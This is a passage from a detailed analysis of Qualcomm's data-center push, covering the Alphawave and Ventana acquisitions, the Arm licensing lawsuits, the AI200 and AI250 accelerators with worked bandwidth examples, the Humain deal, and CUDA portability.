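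The companies used a scheme of arrangement, a British procedure in which shareholders and then a court must approve a takeover. If both approve, every shareholder must sell, even those who object. Alphawave's shareholders voted on August 5.

Qualcomm and Alphawave met the regulatory conditions on November 27, less than six months after the firm offer. Qualcomm's first bid for Autotalks had failed after ten months of antitrust scrutiny. The Alphawave deal probably fared better because Qualcomm had no large business in data-center links for Alphawave to compete with, whereas Qualcomm and Autotalks both made car radio chips.

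Qualcomm completed its purchase of Alphawave on December 18, 2025, about a quarter ahead of schedule. In its announcement, Qualcomm (2025) said Alphawave's links complement its own Oryon CPUs and Hexagon NPUs.

### What Qualcomm paid and what it got

Qualcomm recorded a purchase price of $2.3 billion for Alphawave. It paid about $1.8 billion of that with 11 million of its own shares, including some special shares for Alphawave's executives, and $301 million in cash. The new shares increased Qualcomm's share count by about 1%, and the company bought back almost four times as many in the nine months to June 2026.

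Qualcomm may have been prepared to pay much more in cash. In September 2025 it held $2.3 billion in restricted cash, probably set aside for the bid, and the following June it held none.

Press reports often give a price of $2.4 billion, which Verdict describes as the implied enterprise value (the value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash). Neither this figure nor the accounting price includes all the pay that the executives will earn by staying. The total cost is about $2.8 billion after adding that pay and the convertible bonds to the accounting price and subtracting Alphawave's cash.

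A buyer has to divide the purchase price among the things it acquired. Qualcomm's division was still preliminary in June 2026:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash | 51 |
| Intangible assets, mostly finished technology | 239 |
| Unfinished research and development | 107 |
| Other assets | 288 |
| Convertible bonds | −278 |
| Other liabilities | −343 |
| Goodwill | 2,210 |
| Total price | 2,274 |

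Goodwill is what remains of the price after a buyer has valued everything it can identify separately. In the Alphawave deal it makes up 97% of the price, and Qualcomm attributes it mainly to Alphawave's "assembled workforce". Accounting rules do not let a buyer list employees as a separate asset, because it does not own them and they can leave. Their value is included in goodwill instead, along with the value of the extra sales the buyer hopes for.

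Goodwill is 97% of the price Qualcomm paid, partly because Alphawave's debts and other liabilities cancel out most of its other assets. Before subtracting those liabilities, goodwill is 76% of the assets. Some of it represents expected sales, so the 97% shouldn't all be counted as money spent on engineers. Even so, Qualcomm valued the finished and unfinished technology at no more than $346 million, less than a sixth of the goodwill.

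That valuation makes sense in a business where products age quickly. Qualcomm is spreading the cost of the finished technology over about five years. Its roadmap goes from 800-gigabit links in 2025 to 1.6 terabits in 2026 and 2027, then 3.2 terabits in 2028. The designs Alphawave had already finished will soon be out of date, so the purchase's value depends largely on whether the same people can design the next two generations.

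To keep Alphawave's most senior people, Qualcomm gave certain executives shares in a subsidiary that they can exchange one for one for Qualcomm shares. These were worth an estimated $746 million. Qualcomm counted $453 million of that as part of the purchase price. The other $293 million depends on four more years of service, so Qualcomm will expense it as pay over that time, at an average of about $73 million a year. The offer documents include "clawback agreements" with Pialis, Jonathan Rogers and Rajeevan Mahadevan, which presumably let Qualcomm take back shares from anyone who leaves early.

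The four years end in December 2029, just after the fiscal year in which Qualcomm aims for more than $15 billion in data-center revenue, so the executives have a strong reason to stay until the results are known. Qualcomm describes no similar condition for Alphawave's other engineers, who presumably do most of the design work and whom competitors could try to hire.

Qualcomm assigned all of Alphawave's goodwill to its Data Center business. It reduces the recorded value of the finished technology on a fixed schedule, but it has to check the goodwill regularly and record a loss only if the business is no longer worth enough to support it. A large write-down would be a clear sign that Qualcomm had paid too much, but the absence of one would show only that Qualcomm's own forecasts still supported the value.

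### Pialis's data-center business

Pialis's job as general manager of Data Center is much broader than his old one. He is responsible for connectivity, custom silicon, Qualcomm's AI accelerators and its planned server CPUs. The company sells all four under the name Dragonfly, which Qualcomm (2026) describes as a single platform for whole racks of equipment. Qualcomm had developed accelerators long before it bought Alphawave, so putting Pialis in charge of them suggests it wanted his experience with data-center customers as well as his company's circuits.

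The first sales came from Alphawave's existing business. *Qualcomm stirs AI data center competition with CPUs, ASICs, and accelerators* (Liu, 2026) traces Dragonfly's SerDes and PAM4 signal processors to the acquisition. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026 Data Center Announcements* (2026) identifies the connectivity line as Alphawave's and the first of the four product lines to be ready. SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) says that Qualcomm's data-center hardware sales that year were more or less limited to Alphawave's SerDes customers and that "none of it is intrinsically Qualcomm".

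SemiAccurate is probably right about 2026, so Qualcomm's early connectivity sales are weak evidence about whether the two companies are worth more together. That doesn't make the purchase a failure, since buying existing customers is a normal way to enter a market.

The sales were also small. Qualcomm's nonreportable segments, which include Data Center, took in $165 million in the June 2026 quarter, up from $54 million a year earlier. That figure includes Alphawave's results, according to Qualcomm's *FY2026 1st Quarter Earnings Release* (2026), but Qualcomm does not publish them separately. It is unclear whether the growth continued. The segments took in $353 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, but Qualcomm's full-year results leave only $356 million outside its main lines. Either sales almost stopped in the September quarter, which seems unlikely, or Qualcomm recorded a deduction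 or counted some sales elsewhere.

New customers are better evidence than inherited ones. Pialis said in June that his team had won two major custom-silicon deals with hyperscalers in its first six months, and that meaningful revenue would start at the end of 2026. Qualcomm's size may have helped, because hyperscalers need a custom-chip supplier that can secure factory capacity. Telecompaper's *Amazon endorses Qualcomm server chips in major order* reported that Amazon agreed in September to work with Qualcomm on optical links that use its SerDes. In November, Qualcomm kept its target of $5 billion in data-center revenue for fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes. Qualcomm will need far more than Alphawave's old customers to reach that target.

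Owning Alphawave could also put Qualcomm in conflict with some of Alphawave's customers, which make their own data-center chips and may now be licensing a critical design from a competitor. They could stay if Alphawave's designs are the best available, or switch to a supplier that does not compete with them.

The technical case for combining the companies depends on products not yet on sale. Qualcomm plans to use Alphawave's technology in its C1000 server CPU, due in 2028, to move more than 2 terabytes a second in and out of the processor. TECH+'s *QualcommのAIデータセンター向けDragonflyはCPOへ向かうのか？* (2026) suggests that the C1000 and an accelerator due the same year could also use Alphawave's optical technology. The article bases this on Qualcomm's August 2026 talk about chiplets and co-packaged optics at the Hot Interconnects conference.

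## Ventana, the Tenstorrent reports and the choice of processor design

Alphawave gave Qualcomm technology for linking chips, but a server CPU like the planned C1000 also needs cores, the parts of a processor that each run their own stream of instructions. Qualcomm's own core design, Oryon, uses Arm's instruction set under a license that the two companies have fought over in court since 2022. In December 2025, the month it completed the Alphawave purchase, Qualcomm bought Ventana Micro Systems, a small company that designs server cores for RISC-V, an open-standard instruction set.

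### The CPU's work beside accelerators

A server's CPU handles users' requests and directs the accelerators. If a model has 100 stages and each stage needs ten kernels, the CPU starts 1,000 kernels for every token. At 5 microseconds each, that takes 5 milliseconds. The accelerators in the earlier example need 12.5 milliseconds per token, so they don't have to wait for the CPU. If faster memory cut their time to 4 milliseconds, they would have to wait. Engineers can avoid much of this work by recording the sequence of kernels once and letting the accelerators replay it, but the CPU still has to prepare each new group of requests.

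Agents need much more from the CPU. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug. The accelerators write 400 tokens of code in 5 seconds, and then a CPU compiles and tests the code for 15 seconds. Ten rounds take 200 seconds, 150 of them on the CPU. Doubling the CPU's speed would save 75 seconds, compared with 25 for doubling the accelerators' speed. The operator also needs a lot of CPUs, because each agent spends three times as long running programs as writing code. While the accelerators write code for 50 users, CPUs have to run programs for another 150.

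### Arm licenses and RISC-V

Each command in an instruction set has its own number. The command "add the values in slots 1 and 2 and put the result in slot 3" is 8B020023 in hexadecimal on a 64-bit Arm processor and 002081B3 on a RISC-V one. A program compiled for one therefore can't run directly on the other, even if both processors add equally fast.

Arm sells two main kinds of license. One covers finished cores that a chip company can put into its products. The other, an architecture license, lets the company design its own cores that use Arm's instruction set. Qualcomm has both. As 王 (2026) explains in *高通与Arm多年法律纠纷再迎裁决*, Qualcomm moved over the years from Arm's standard cores to modified ones and then to its own Oryon cores. It therefore depends less on Arm's designs now, but still needs permission to use the instruction set.

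| | Arm's finished core | Own core, Arm instruction set | Own core, RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the core | Arm | Chip company | Chip company |
| Fees to Arm | Yes | Yes | None |
| Who controls the instruction set | Arm | Arm | An open standards body; companies may add commands |
| Server software available | Wide range | Wide range | Narrower range |

Anyone can use the RISC-V instruction set for free, but designing a good core still costs money, and companies such as Ventana keep their designs private and charge for them. A chip company that chooses RISC-V saves only the fee to Arm, and has to weigh that saving against the cost of moving software to RISC-V.

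If Arm's fee were 5% of the price of a $4,000 server CPU, or $200, and using RISC-V required an extra $300 million of software and testing, a company would need to sell 1.5 million CPUs to break even. These numbers are illustrative, since the real fees are confidential. RISC-V is easier to justify for a small controller inside a phone chip, because the controller runs only the chipmaker's own code and ships in huge numbers. Qualcomm has used RISC-V for such controllers for years, while the main CPUs in its phone chips still use Arm.

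Much server software is easy to move to RISC-V in principle. Linux and the main compilers already support it, so an engineer with a program's source code can often just recompile it. Other software is harder to move, such as video and encryption routines tuned by hand for one instruction set, programs that generate machine code as they run, and commercial software whose owner sees too few customers to justify a new version. Cloud operators have been porting software to Arm since at least 2018, when Amazon began renting out servers with its own Arm-based CPUs. A RISC-V server CPU would require repeating a good part of that work.

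RISC-V's other attraction is control, since no company can cancel the right to use an open standard. But using the standard doesn't entitle a company to the tests and fixes that an Arm licensee can demand under its contract. Qualcomm's disputes with Arm were about both the right to use Arm's technology and the supply of tests and fixes.

### Nuvia and Oryon

Qualcomm had tried to enter the server market before with Centriq, an Arm-based CPU that it launched in 2017 and largely abandoned the following year. In 2021 it bought Nuvia, a startup founded by former Apple chip designers, for $1.4 billion. Nuvia was developing a server CPU, but Qualcomm put the team to work on laptop chips first. That work produced Oryon, which reached PCs in mid-2024 and high-end phones later that year. Oryon will most likely be the basis of the C1000 too.

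Qualcomm bought Nuvia partly to pay Arm less. It had projected savings of up to $1.4 billion a year, according to *Qualcomm wins a legal battle over Arm chip licensing* (Roth, 2024). Savings at that rate would have covered Nuvia's price in a year, but $1.4 billion was the maximum, and the actual savings could have been much smaller.

Nuvia had its own architecture license from Arm, with its own fees. After Qualcomm bought Nuvia, Qualcomm said its existing Arm license covered Nuvia's unfinished cores. Arm said that Nuvia's rights had ended and that Qualcomm needed Arm's consent to keep using the work.

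### Arm's lawsuit over Oryon

Arm sued Qualcomm on August 31, 2022. According to Qualcomm's June 2026 quarterly filing, Arm asked the court to order Qualcomm to stop using and destroy all technology developed under Nuvia's license, which in Arm's view included the Oryon cores. If Arm had won that order, Qualcomm would have lost its main PC product and its best phone chips.

The trial began in Delaware on December 16, 2024. The jury heard three days of evidence and deliberated for ten hours, according to *Qualcomm Wins Jury Verdict Defeating Arm Chip Licensing Claims* by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented Qualcomm. On December 20, the jury found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's license and that Qualcomm's own agreement covered CPUs containing Nuvia's designs. The jurors could not agree on whether Nuvia had breached its license.

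The second finding was the most valuable to Qualcomm because it covered future products as well as past ones. It also settled much of the dispute over money. heise's *ARM loses across the board to Qualcomm* notes that Qualcomm's license terms, including its fees, now apply in place of Nuvia's.

On September 30, 2025, the court upheld the verdict, ruled for Nuvia on the question that had divided the jury, and dismissed Arm's remaining claims. Qualcomm (2025) called this a "complete victory". Arm appealed the next day, and the appeal was still pending when Qualcomm published its July 2026 filing. Oryon's legal position is therefore strong but not final, since an appeals court could order a new trial.

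Arm had also threatened to end Qualcomm's own license. On October 22, 2024, it sent Qualcomm a notice alleging breaches and claiming the right to end the license if Qualcomm did not fix them within 60 days. The deadline fell on December 21, one day after the verdict. Arm withdrew the notice in January 2025 and said it had no current plan to end the license, but it reserved its rights while the litigation continued. Nearly all of Qualcomm's chip business relied on that license, so the threat was a stronger reason to develop an alternative than any saving on fees.

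### Qualcomm's lawsuit and the $2 verdict

Qualcomm had filed its own suit against Arm on April 18, 2024, over technical material that it said Arm was obliged to provide. It later added claims about Arm threatening to end its license, publicizing that threat, the prices Arm offered for finished cores and Arm's conduct in negotiations. Heise had expected the trial in March 2026, but it was set for October 5.

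Qualcomm's technical complaint was that Arm withheld software patches and the Arm Compliance Kit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. Designers use the kit to check that a new core carries out every instruction exactly as Arm specifies. Even a rare error could make ordinary programs crash, so a company cannot safely sell a core it has not fully tested. Qualcomm also said Arm's actions had complicated its talks with customers, including Meta.

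On October 13, after a five-day trial, the jury found that Arm had breached the architecture license and had intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's relationship with Meta. It awarded Qualcomm $1 for each claim and rejected its other four, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026). Arm had argued that Qualcomm had not proved significant financial harm, and the size of the award suggests that the jury agreed.

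Both companies declared victory. 大原 (2026), in *Qualcommとの特許係争で「完敗」続きのArm 両社の狙いは何か*, says that Arm has formally suffered a run of complete defeats in the litigation. That is fair for the 2024 case but too strong for this one, in which Arm won four of six claims and lost $2.

The finding of a breach could still be worth far more than the damages. Qualcomm argues that it triggers a license clause that would free the company from royalties for five years. The license runs until 2033, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elmarasztalták az Armot a Qualcomm elleni perben* (2026), so five years would cover most of the remaining term. The judge had not yet decided whether the clause applies when the jury finished. 王 puts the amount at stake in the billions of dollars, which implies royalties of at least $400 million a year.

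A ruling for Qualcomm would weaken the financial case for RISC-V in the short run, because Qualcomm would pay little or nothing for Arm's instruction set. The ruling would not help after 2033, when Qualcomm will need a new agreement with Arm, which it has spent years suing. A new server CPU takes several years to design, so Qualcomm would have to start on an alternative well before 2033, even if it only wanted one as leverage in negotiations.

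Arm has also become a competitor, and now sells its own server processor, the AGI CPU. *Jury Rules Against Arm Holdings* (Prior, 2026) describes a scenario from analysts in which the AGI CPU brings in $15 billion a year by Arm's fiscal 2031, compared with $10 billion from licensing. Those figures are speculative, but if Arm comes close to them, it will earn more by selling a server CPU than by licensing one to Qualcomm, and the two companies will be pursuing the same few customers.

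### What Ventana brought

Balaji Baktha and Greg Favor founded Ventana in California in 2018. They had worked on some of the first 64-bit Arm processors for servers, so they had already faced the problem of selling data centers a CPU with an unfamiliar instruction set.

Ventana's cores are called Veyron. The second version, announced in 2023, puts up to 32 cores on a chiplet and up to six chiplets in a package, for a maximum of 192 cores. Customers could license the core design or buy finished chiplets and combine them with their own. An accelerator company, for example, could add a Ventana CPU to its package without designing its own. This use of chiplets fits well with Alphawave's work on the links between them. Ventana had not announced a hyperscaler as a customer, so its designs were still unproven at scale.

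Qualcomm said in its December 2025 announcement that Ventana's RISC-V work would run alongside the development of Oryon. This is sensible because Oryon already has products, customers and a lot of compatible software, and replacing it would mean giving those up just after Qualcomm had won the right to keep them. However, Qualcomm has to pay for two lines of CPU design. Some of the work carries over between them, because most of what makes a core fast, such as predicting which instruction comes next and fetching data early, depends little on the instruction set.

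Qualcomm did not disclose what it paid for Ventana, so any figure in the press is an estimate. In its accounts, Qualcomm reports spending a total of $1.1 billion on seven businesses it does not name. Ventana is almost certainly one of them, so it cost less than $1.1 billion and probably far less than Nuvia.

The same accounts hint at where Qualcomm expects to use these purchases. It assigned $661 million of the seven businesses' goodwill to its main chip segment and only $76 million to Data Center. Either Ventana was cheap, or Qualcomm assigned most of Ventana's value to the main segment, which makes chips for phones, cars and industrial devices. RISC-V is also easier to introduce in those products than in servers, because Qualcomm controls more of the software that those products run.

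### Nuvia's engineers after the purchase

Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein have warned that Nuvia engineers left Qualcomm once their retention periods ended. Executives from Alphawave and Modular have four-year retention periods.

Nuvia is only a partial warning about losing acquired engineers. The team stayed long enough to produce Oryon, which by itself probably justified the price. But Nuvia set out to build a server CPU, and Qualcomm does not plan to sell one until fiscal 2028, seven years after the purchase. Anyone who left in the meantime took experience that Qualcomm still needed.

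The risk could be greater at Ventana. RISC-V server CPUs are probably further from large-scale sales than Oryon was in 2021, so the work may well outlast a four-year condition. Experienced CPU designers are also scarce, and RISC-V lets them start a new company without a license from anyone. Qualcomm's quarterly filing describes retention terms for the executives of its two largest purchases but gives no such terms for Ventana's staff.

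### Reports of talks with Tenstorrent

In June 2026, The Information reported that Qualcomm was in talks to buy Tenstorrent, a startup that designs AI accelerators and RISC-V CPU cores. Its chief executive, Jim Keller, is one of the best-known processor designers and has worked at AMD, Apple, Tesla and Intel.

钛媒体's *高通洽谈收购Tenstorrent，补强人工智能芯片研发实力* reported a price of at least $8 billion to $10 billion, far above Tenstorrent's previous valuation. It was unclear whether part of the price would depend on performance targets, and the talks could still have failed.

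A deal of that size would have been about four times the size of the Alphawave purchase. Qualcomm had $8.3 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, so it would probably have had to borrow or pay largely in shares. Shilov's *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* (2026) gives the same price range in its headline and has the subheading "But for what?" Qualcomm already had its own accelerators and, since December, its own RISC-V server team. Tenstorrent would have added a second version of each, along with Keller and his engineers.

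A few weeks later, Keller told a media event in Tokyo that Tenstorrent had not been in acquisition talks with Qualcomm. He said the company was concentrating on its own business, including licensing its designs and building high-end AI systems in Japan and elsewhere (Farooque (2026), in *Qualcomm's Tenstorrent Deal Looks Less Likely*). His denial covers past talks as well as current ones, so it directly contradicts The Information's account. An executive in Keller's position has reasons to deny talks that are unfinished or have failed, but outsiders had no way to check the original report either.

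Neither Qualcomm nor Tenstorrent has since announced a deal between them. Eight days after the first Tenstorrent reports, Qualcomm announced its agreement to buy Modular, whose software is meant to make the choice of chip matter less.

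## Qualcomm's own data-center accelerators and the Humain order

Qualcomm wants its own accelerators to be among the data-center chips that run Modular's software. But by early December 2026, only selected customers could try the AI200, the first of its new generation of accelerators. Humain, a Saudi company that plans to install the new accelerators on a large scale, was known to have received only 1,024 older ones.

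### From the Cloud AI 100 to Dragonfly

Qualcomm's earlier accelerator was the Cloud AI 100. Its Ultra version has 128 gigabytes of memory and uses 150 watts, according to Qualcomm's *Cloud AI 100 Ultra*. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced two successors for inference, the AI200 and the AI250 (Qualcomm, 2025). Both use data-center versions of Hexagon, the NPU design in Qualcomm's phone chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm unveils AI200 and AI250 AI inference accelerators*.

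Qualcomm designed a rack around each accelerator. An AI200 card has 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, the low-power DRAM that phones use, and a rack holds 56 cards. According to Qualcomm's *AI200*, the rack has 43 terabytes of memory and draws 140 kilowatts, more than 100 average American homes use. (Qualcomm announced 160 kilowatts in 2025.) Liquid flowing past the chips cools them, although Qualcomm also lists air cooling. Cards in a rack exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for cards in ordinary computers, and Ethernet links the racks. The AI250 has the same memory capacity and rack power as the AI200, but much faster memory access.

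At its investor day on June 24, 2026, Qualcomm (2026) put both accelerators under the Dragonfly name and added a third, the AI300, with newer and faster links between cards. It also confirmed that the C1000 server CPU will use more than 250 Oryon cores spread over several chiplets. Meta plans to use the C1000 in its servers.

| Product | Qualcomm's timetable | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
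| Cloud AI 100 | Already on sale | Delivered to customers, including Humain |
| Alphawave's link chips | Revenue growth from fiscal 2026 | On sale |
| AI200 | On sale in 2026 | Selected customers can test it |
| AI250 | Samples in mid-2027 | In development |
| AI300 | Samples in 2028 | In development |
| C1000 CPU | Production in the second half of 2028 | In development |

According to WebWire's *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*, the cloud company Cirrascale began letting selected customers try the AI200 with their own models on November 17, 2026. Those customers can then move on to regular use. This just about meets Qualcomm's 2026 date but falls well short of large-scale sales. Qualcomm's investor-day slides show that it expects significant accelerator revenue to start in the second half of fiscal 2027, a period that begins in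 spring 2027.

The AI250 may be running later than first planned. In 2025, Converge Digest expected it in early 2027, but Qualcomm now plans only to send customers early test samples by mid-2027, so general sales could easily slip into 2028.

Qualcomm also plans slower versions for China that stay within US export limits, according to *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026). Chinese companies are Qualcomm's largest group of customers, but buyers there are under pressure to choose domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

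### Why memory limits the speed of text

In decode, an accelerator rereads the model's weights for every token, as in the earlier phone example. With a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads.

The Cloud AI 100 Ultra can read 548 billion bytes a second. With one-byte weights, that supplies enough data for about 1.1 trillion operations a second. The card can do 870 trillion, so about 99.9% of its calculating power goes unused. (Qualcomm's *Cloud AI 100 Ultra* specifications elsewhere give 618 trillion, which barely changes the result.) A faster processor would not help this user, but faster memory would. The most tokens per second that one user can get is therefore:

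memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The next table applies this to the earlier example of a model with 400 billion one-byte weights, or 400 gigabytes.

| Accelerator | Memory per card | Bandwidth per card | Cards needed | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 128 GB | 0.55 TB/s | 4 | 5.5 |
| AI200 | 768 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 1 | 18 |
| AI250 | 768 GB | 133 TB/s ("effective") | 1 | 333 |

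Real speeds would be lower, because the estimate leaves out calculation and communication time. An AI200 card uses the same general type of memory as the phone in the earlier example, but it has over 90 times the bandwidth because it reads from many more memory chips at once.

Eighteen tokens a second is faster than most people read but slow for an agent. One that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code before answering would take four and a half minutes. Spreading the model over eight AI200 cards would cut that to about 34 seconds, plus the time the cards spend exchanging data.

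### The case for large, cheap memory

Most competing accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast but expensive. Nvidia's B300, a 2025 GPU, has 288 gigabytes of it and can read it at 8 terabytes a second. The AI200 has 2.7 times as much memory as the B300 but slightly less bandwidth.

The AI200's extra memory is more useful for models that use only some of their weights for each token. For example, a model with a trillion one-byte weights that uses 40 billion of them at a time would fit on two AI200 cards, which could produce up to 370 tokens a second for one user. Storing the same model would take four B300s. The extra memory is of little use for holding a bigger model that reads all its weights for each token. If such a model filled the AI200's 768 gigabytes, reading it would take 104 milliseconds, so the card would produce fewer than 10 tokens a second.

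Extra memory also makes room for more users. A group of users can share each pass over the weights, but the accelerator also has to store and read a separate record of each user's conversation, called a cache. If the cache takes up 4 gigabytes per user, two cards with the 400-gigabyte model have these limits:

| Users | Two AI200s: tokens per second each | Two AI200s: total | Two B300s: tokens per second each | Two B300s: total |
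|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| 44 | 26 | 1,130 | 28 | 1,220 |
| 284 | 9.6 | 2,730 | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Forty-four users fill the B300s' memory. The AI200s can serve another 240, which more than doubles their total output but slows everyone to under 10 tokens a second. Qualcomm's design therefore suits work where total output matters more than speed, such as captioning a large image archive overnight, and is less attractive for a chatbot whose users expect quick answers. Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, its 2026 successor to the B300.

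LPDDR costs less per gigabyte than HBM, but the memory shortage that hurt Qualcomm's phone business has raised its price since the AI200 was announced. One AI200 rack uses as much memory as about 3,600 phones with 12 gigabytes each. TechInformed noted that Qualcomm gave no prices at the launch, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cost advantage is left.

### Computing beside the memory

The AI250 is supposed to remove the bandwidth limit with a design that Qualcomm calls High Bandwidth Compute (HBC). In an HBM accelerator, every weight travels from the memory to the main processor. HBC stacks memory and simple processors together, so weights travel only a tiny distance. According to Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale*, data goes to the main chip only when necessary.

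A grid of 16,000 by 16,000 weights takes up 256 megabytes. To multiply it by one user's intermediate result, an ordinary accelerator moves all 256 megabytes to its main processor. With HBC, the main processor sends 16,000 numbers to the stack and gets 16,000 back. At 2 bytes each, that is 64 kilobytes, or 4,000 times less data. Moving data takes energy, so this should save power as well as time. The main processor still handles more complicated work, according to Jon Peddie Research.

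Qualcomm calls the AI250's 133 terabytes a second "effective" bandwidth because it applies to work done inside the stacks. For one user, this is up to 18 times faster than the AI200. With many users, the gain depends on how fast the card can calculate, because it must multiply by each weight for every user.

If 50 people use the 400-gigabyte model on one card, the AI200's memory limits output to about 620 tokens a second in total. The AI250's memory could support 11,000, but each token takes 800 billion operations, so the card would need to do almost 9 quadrillion operations a second, ten times the Cloud AI 100 Ultra's rate. At an illustrative 4 quadrillion operations a second, the AI250 would produce 5,000 tokens a second, and its advantage over the AI200 would shrink from 18-fold to eightfold. With 92 users, enough to fill the memory, the advantage would be less than sixfold.

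The AI250 would therefore help most with small groups of users who need very fast answers, as agents often do. It would help less with prefill, which reuses each weight for every token in the prompt, much as serving a large group reuses each weight across users. Operators could leave prefill to other machines. Qualcomm's *AI300* describes software for splitting requests between Qualcomm's hardware and other vendors', which suggests Qualcomm does not expect its accelerators to do every job.

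### Performance claims without outside tests

Qualcomm advertises four to eight times better performance per watt for its AI250 than for GPUs of the same period. This is the company's own estimate, based on memory bandwidth. A card with 18 times the bandwidth may produce only eight times the tokens, as the example with 50 users shows.

Outsiders could check the claim more easily if they knew the chips' calculating speed, but Qualcomm did not disclose it at the 2025 launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm debuts AI200, AI250 data center AI chips* (2025), and the current AI200 and AI250 product pages do not give it either. TechInformed found no third-party benchmarks in the launch materials, and there still appears to be no independent benchmark of the AI200, although Cirrascale's customers can now run their own. Qualcomm did submit the Cloud AI 100 to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, but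 those results are a poor guide to the performance of a card with 13 times the bandwidth.

Jon Peddie Research reports that Microsoft and Meta endorsed HBC in recorded presentations and described themselves as early adopters of Dragonfly technology. They may have seen private test data. But an endorsement requires little of them, and another supplier gives them more leverage over Nvidia.

### Humain's 200 megawatts

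Humain is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025, Qualcomm and Humain announced that they would work together. That October, Qualcomm (2025) said that Humain was "targeting" 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 racks, starting in 2026. This wording is weaker than that of Jon Peddie Research, which says Humain has "committed" to the 200 megawatts. Qualcomm's announcement gives no price or completion date. In November, Qualcomm (2025) announced plans for an engineering center in Riyadh to support the project.

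At 140 kilowatts per rack, 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 racks, or 80,000 cards. The number would be lower if the 200 megawatts also had to cover cooling and other equipment. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain had a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts. At the same rate, Qualcomm's 200 megawatts would be worth roughly $4 billion. If all of that revenue arrived in fiscal 2027, it would make up most of Qualcomm's $5 billion data-center target for that year. The estimate may be too high, because Qualcomm is promising lower costs and the AMD figure may include more than chips. Humain also buys from Nvidia and has a partnership with Groq, another maker of inference chips, so it doesn't depend on Qualcomm's schedule.

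Humain began installing Qualcomm racks in February 2026, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center* (2026). Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* reports that the first phase uses the older Cloud AI 100. If these are Ultra cards, the 1,024 cards use about 154 kilowatts, not counting their servers. That is roughly the power of one AI200 rack, and less than a thousandth of the 200 megawatts.

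In August 2026, Humain announced that Adobe would move some of its captioning work to the site, according to Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads onto HUMAIN* (2026). Captioning fits the AI200 well, for the reasons above. But the announcement mentions only "Dragonfly AI accelerators", and even selected Cirrascale customers had to wait until November for the AI200, so Adobe may well have started on the older cards.

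Neither company appears to have announced a delivery of AI200 racks to Humain by early December, though a few racks before the end of the year would technically meet the 2026 start date. In late 2025, Amon did not expect data-center revenue to take off until fiscal 2028, though he thought Humain would probably bring some of it forward to fiscal 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*.

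### Connecting Qualcomm's CPUs to Nvidia's accelerators

Qualcomm also has a plan for customers who want to keep using Nvidia's accelerators. In May 2025, Nvidia opened NVLink, its fast chip-to-chip link, to other companies' processors through its NVLink Fusion program. Qualcomm said it would make server CPUs that could connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink.

Most CPUs communicate with accelerators over PCIe. In Nvidia's 2025 systems, NVLink gave each GPU 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about 14 times as much as a standard PCIe 5.0 slot. A CPU with such a link can feed data to the GPUs much faster and let them use its memory as an extension of their own.

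For Qualcomm, the main attraction is that customers could buy its CPU without moving any AI code, because the GPUs would still run CUDA. But Nvidia controls NVLink and sells its own server CPUs, so Qualcomm would depend on a direct competitor. It is unclear how far the plan has progressed. Qualcomm's announcement of the C1000 lists the open standards PCIe and CXL for connecting accelerators and does not mention NVLink. Qualcomm could still add NVLink to a version of the C1000 or to a later CPU.

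### Customers' code and CUDA

How easily a customer can run existing software on an AI200 depends on how directly that software uses CUDA. Most AI developers write in frameworks such as PyTorch, where an instruction to multiply two matrices does not name a particular chip. The framework picks a kernel, which on an Nvidia GPU usually comes from Nvidia's libraries. If Qualcomm supplies kernels for the same operations, a standard model can run with few changes.

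Qualcomm has done much of this work. Its software supports the leading frameworks, and the company promises "one-click" deployment of models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. That should be enough for many customers who run popular open models.

A company's own CUDA kernels are harder to move. Suppose engineers have invented a faster way for their model to use earlier tokens and have written a CUDA kernel for it. CUDA divides work among thousands of small threads, while an NPU typically works on large blocks of data that the software has to move into place first. The engineers therefore have to rewrite the kernel rather than just recompile it, check that the results match and then tune it.

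A single slow kernel can cancel out the benefit of new hardware. Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, 18 of them in standard kernels and 2 in a custom one. If the standard kernels run at the same speed on the new accelerator but the rewritten custom kernel is ten times slower, each token takes 38 milliseconds, and the customer needs nearly twice as many accelerators. With HBC, the software also has to decide which operations to run beside the memory and which to send to the main processor.

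This barrier is much lower for the largest buyers. If moving and testing the code costs $5 million and the new accelerators save 30%, a company that spends $10 million a year on inference breaks even in 20 months, while a hyperscaler that spends $1 billion a year breaks even in less than a week. AI coding tools can now do much of the rewriting, which helps smaller companies too, but those companies still have to test the result and maintain two versions of the code. Nvidia also keeps improving CUDA, and new models usually run well on its GPUs first.

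With Modular, Qualcomm bought a compiler and a programming language that let developers write kernels for chips from several makers, including Nvidia. If Qualcomm instead kept writing kernels for each new model and each of its accelerators, it would always be catching up.

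## How Modular's software runs one AI model on different chips

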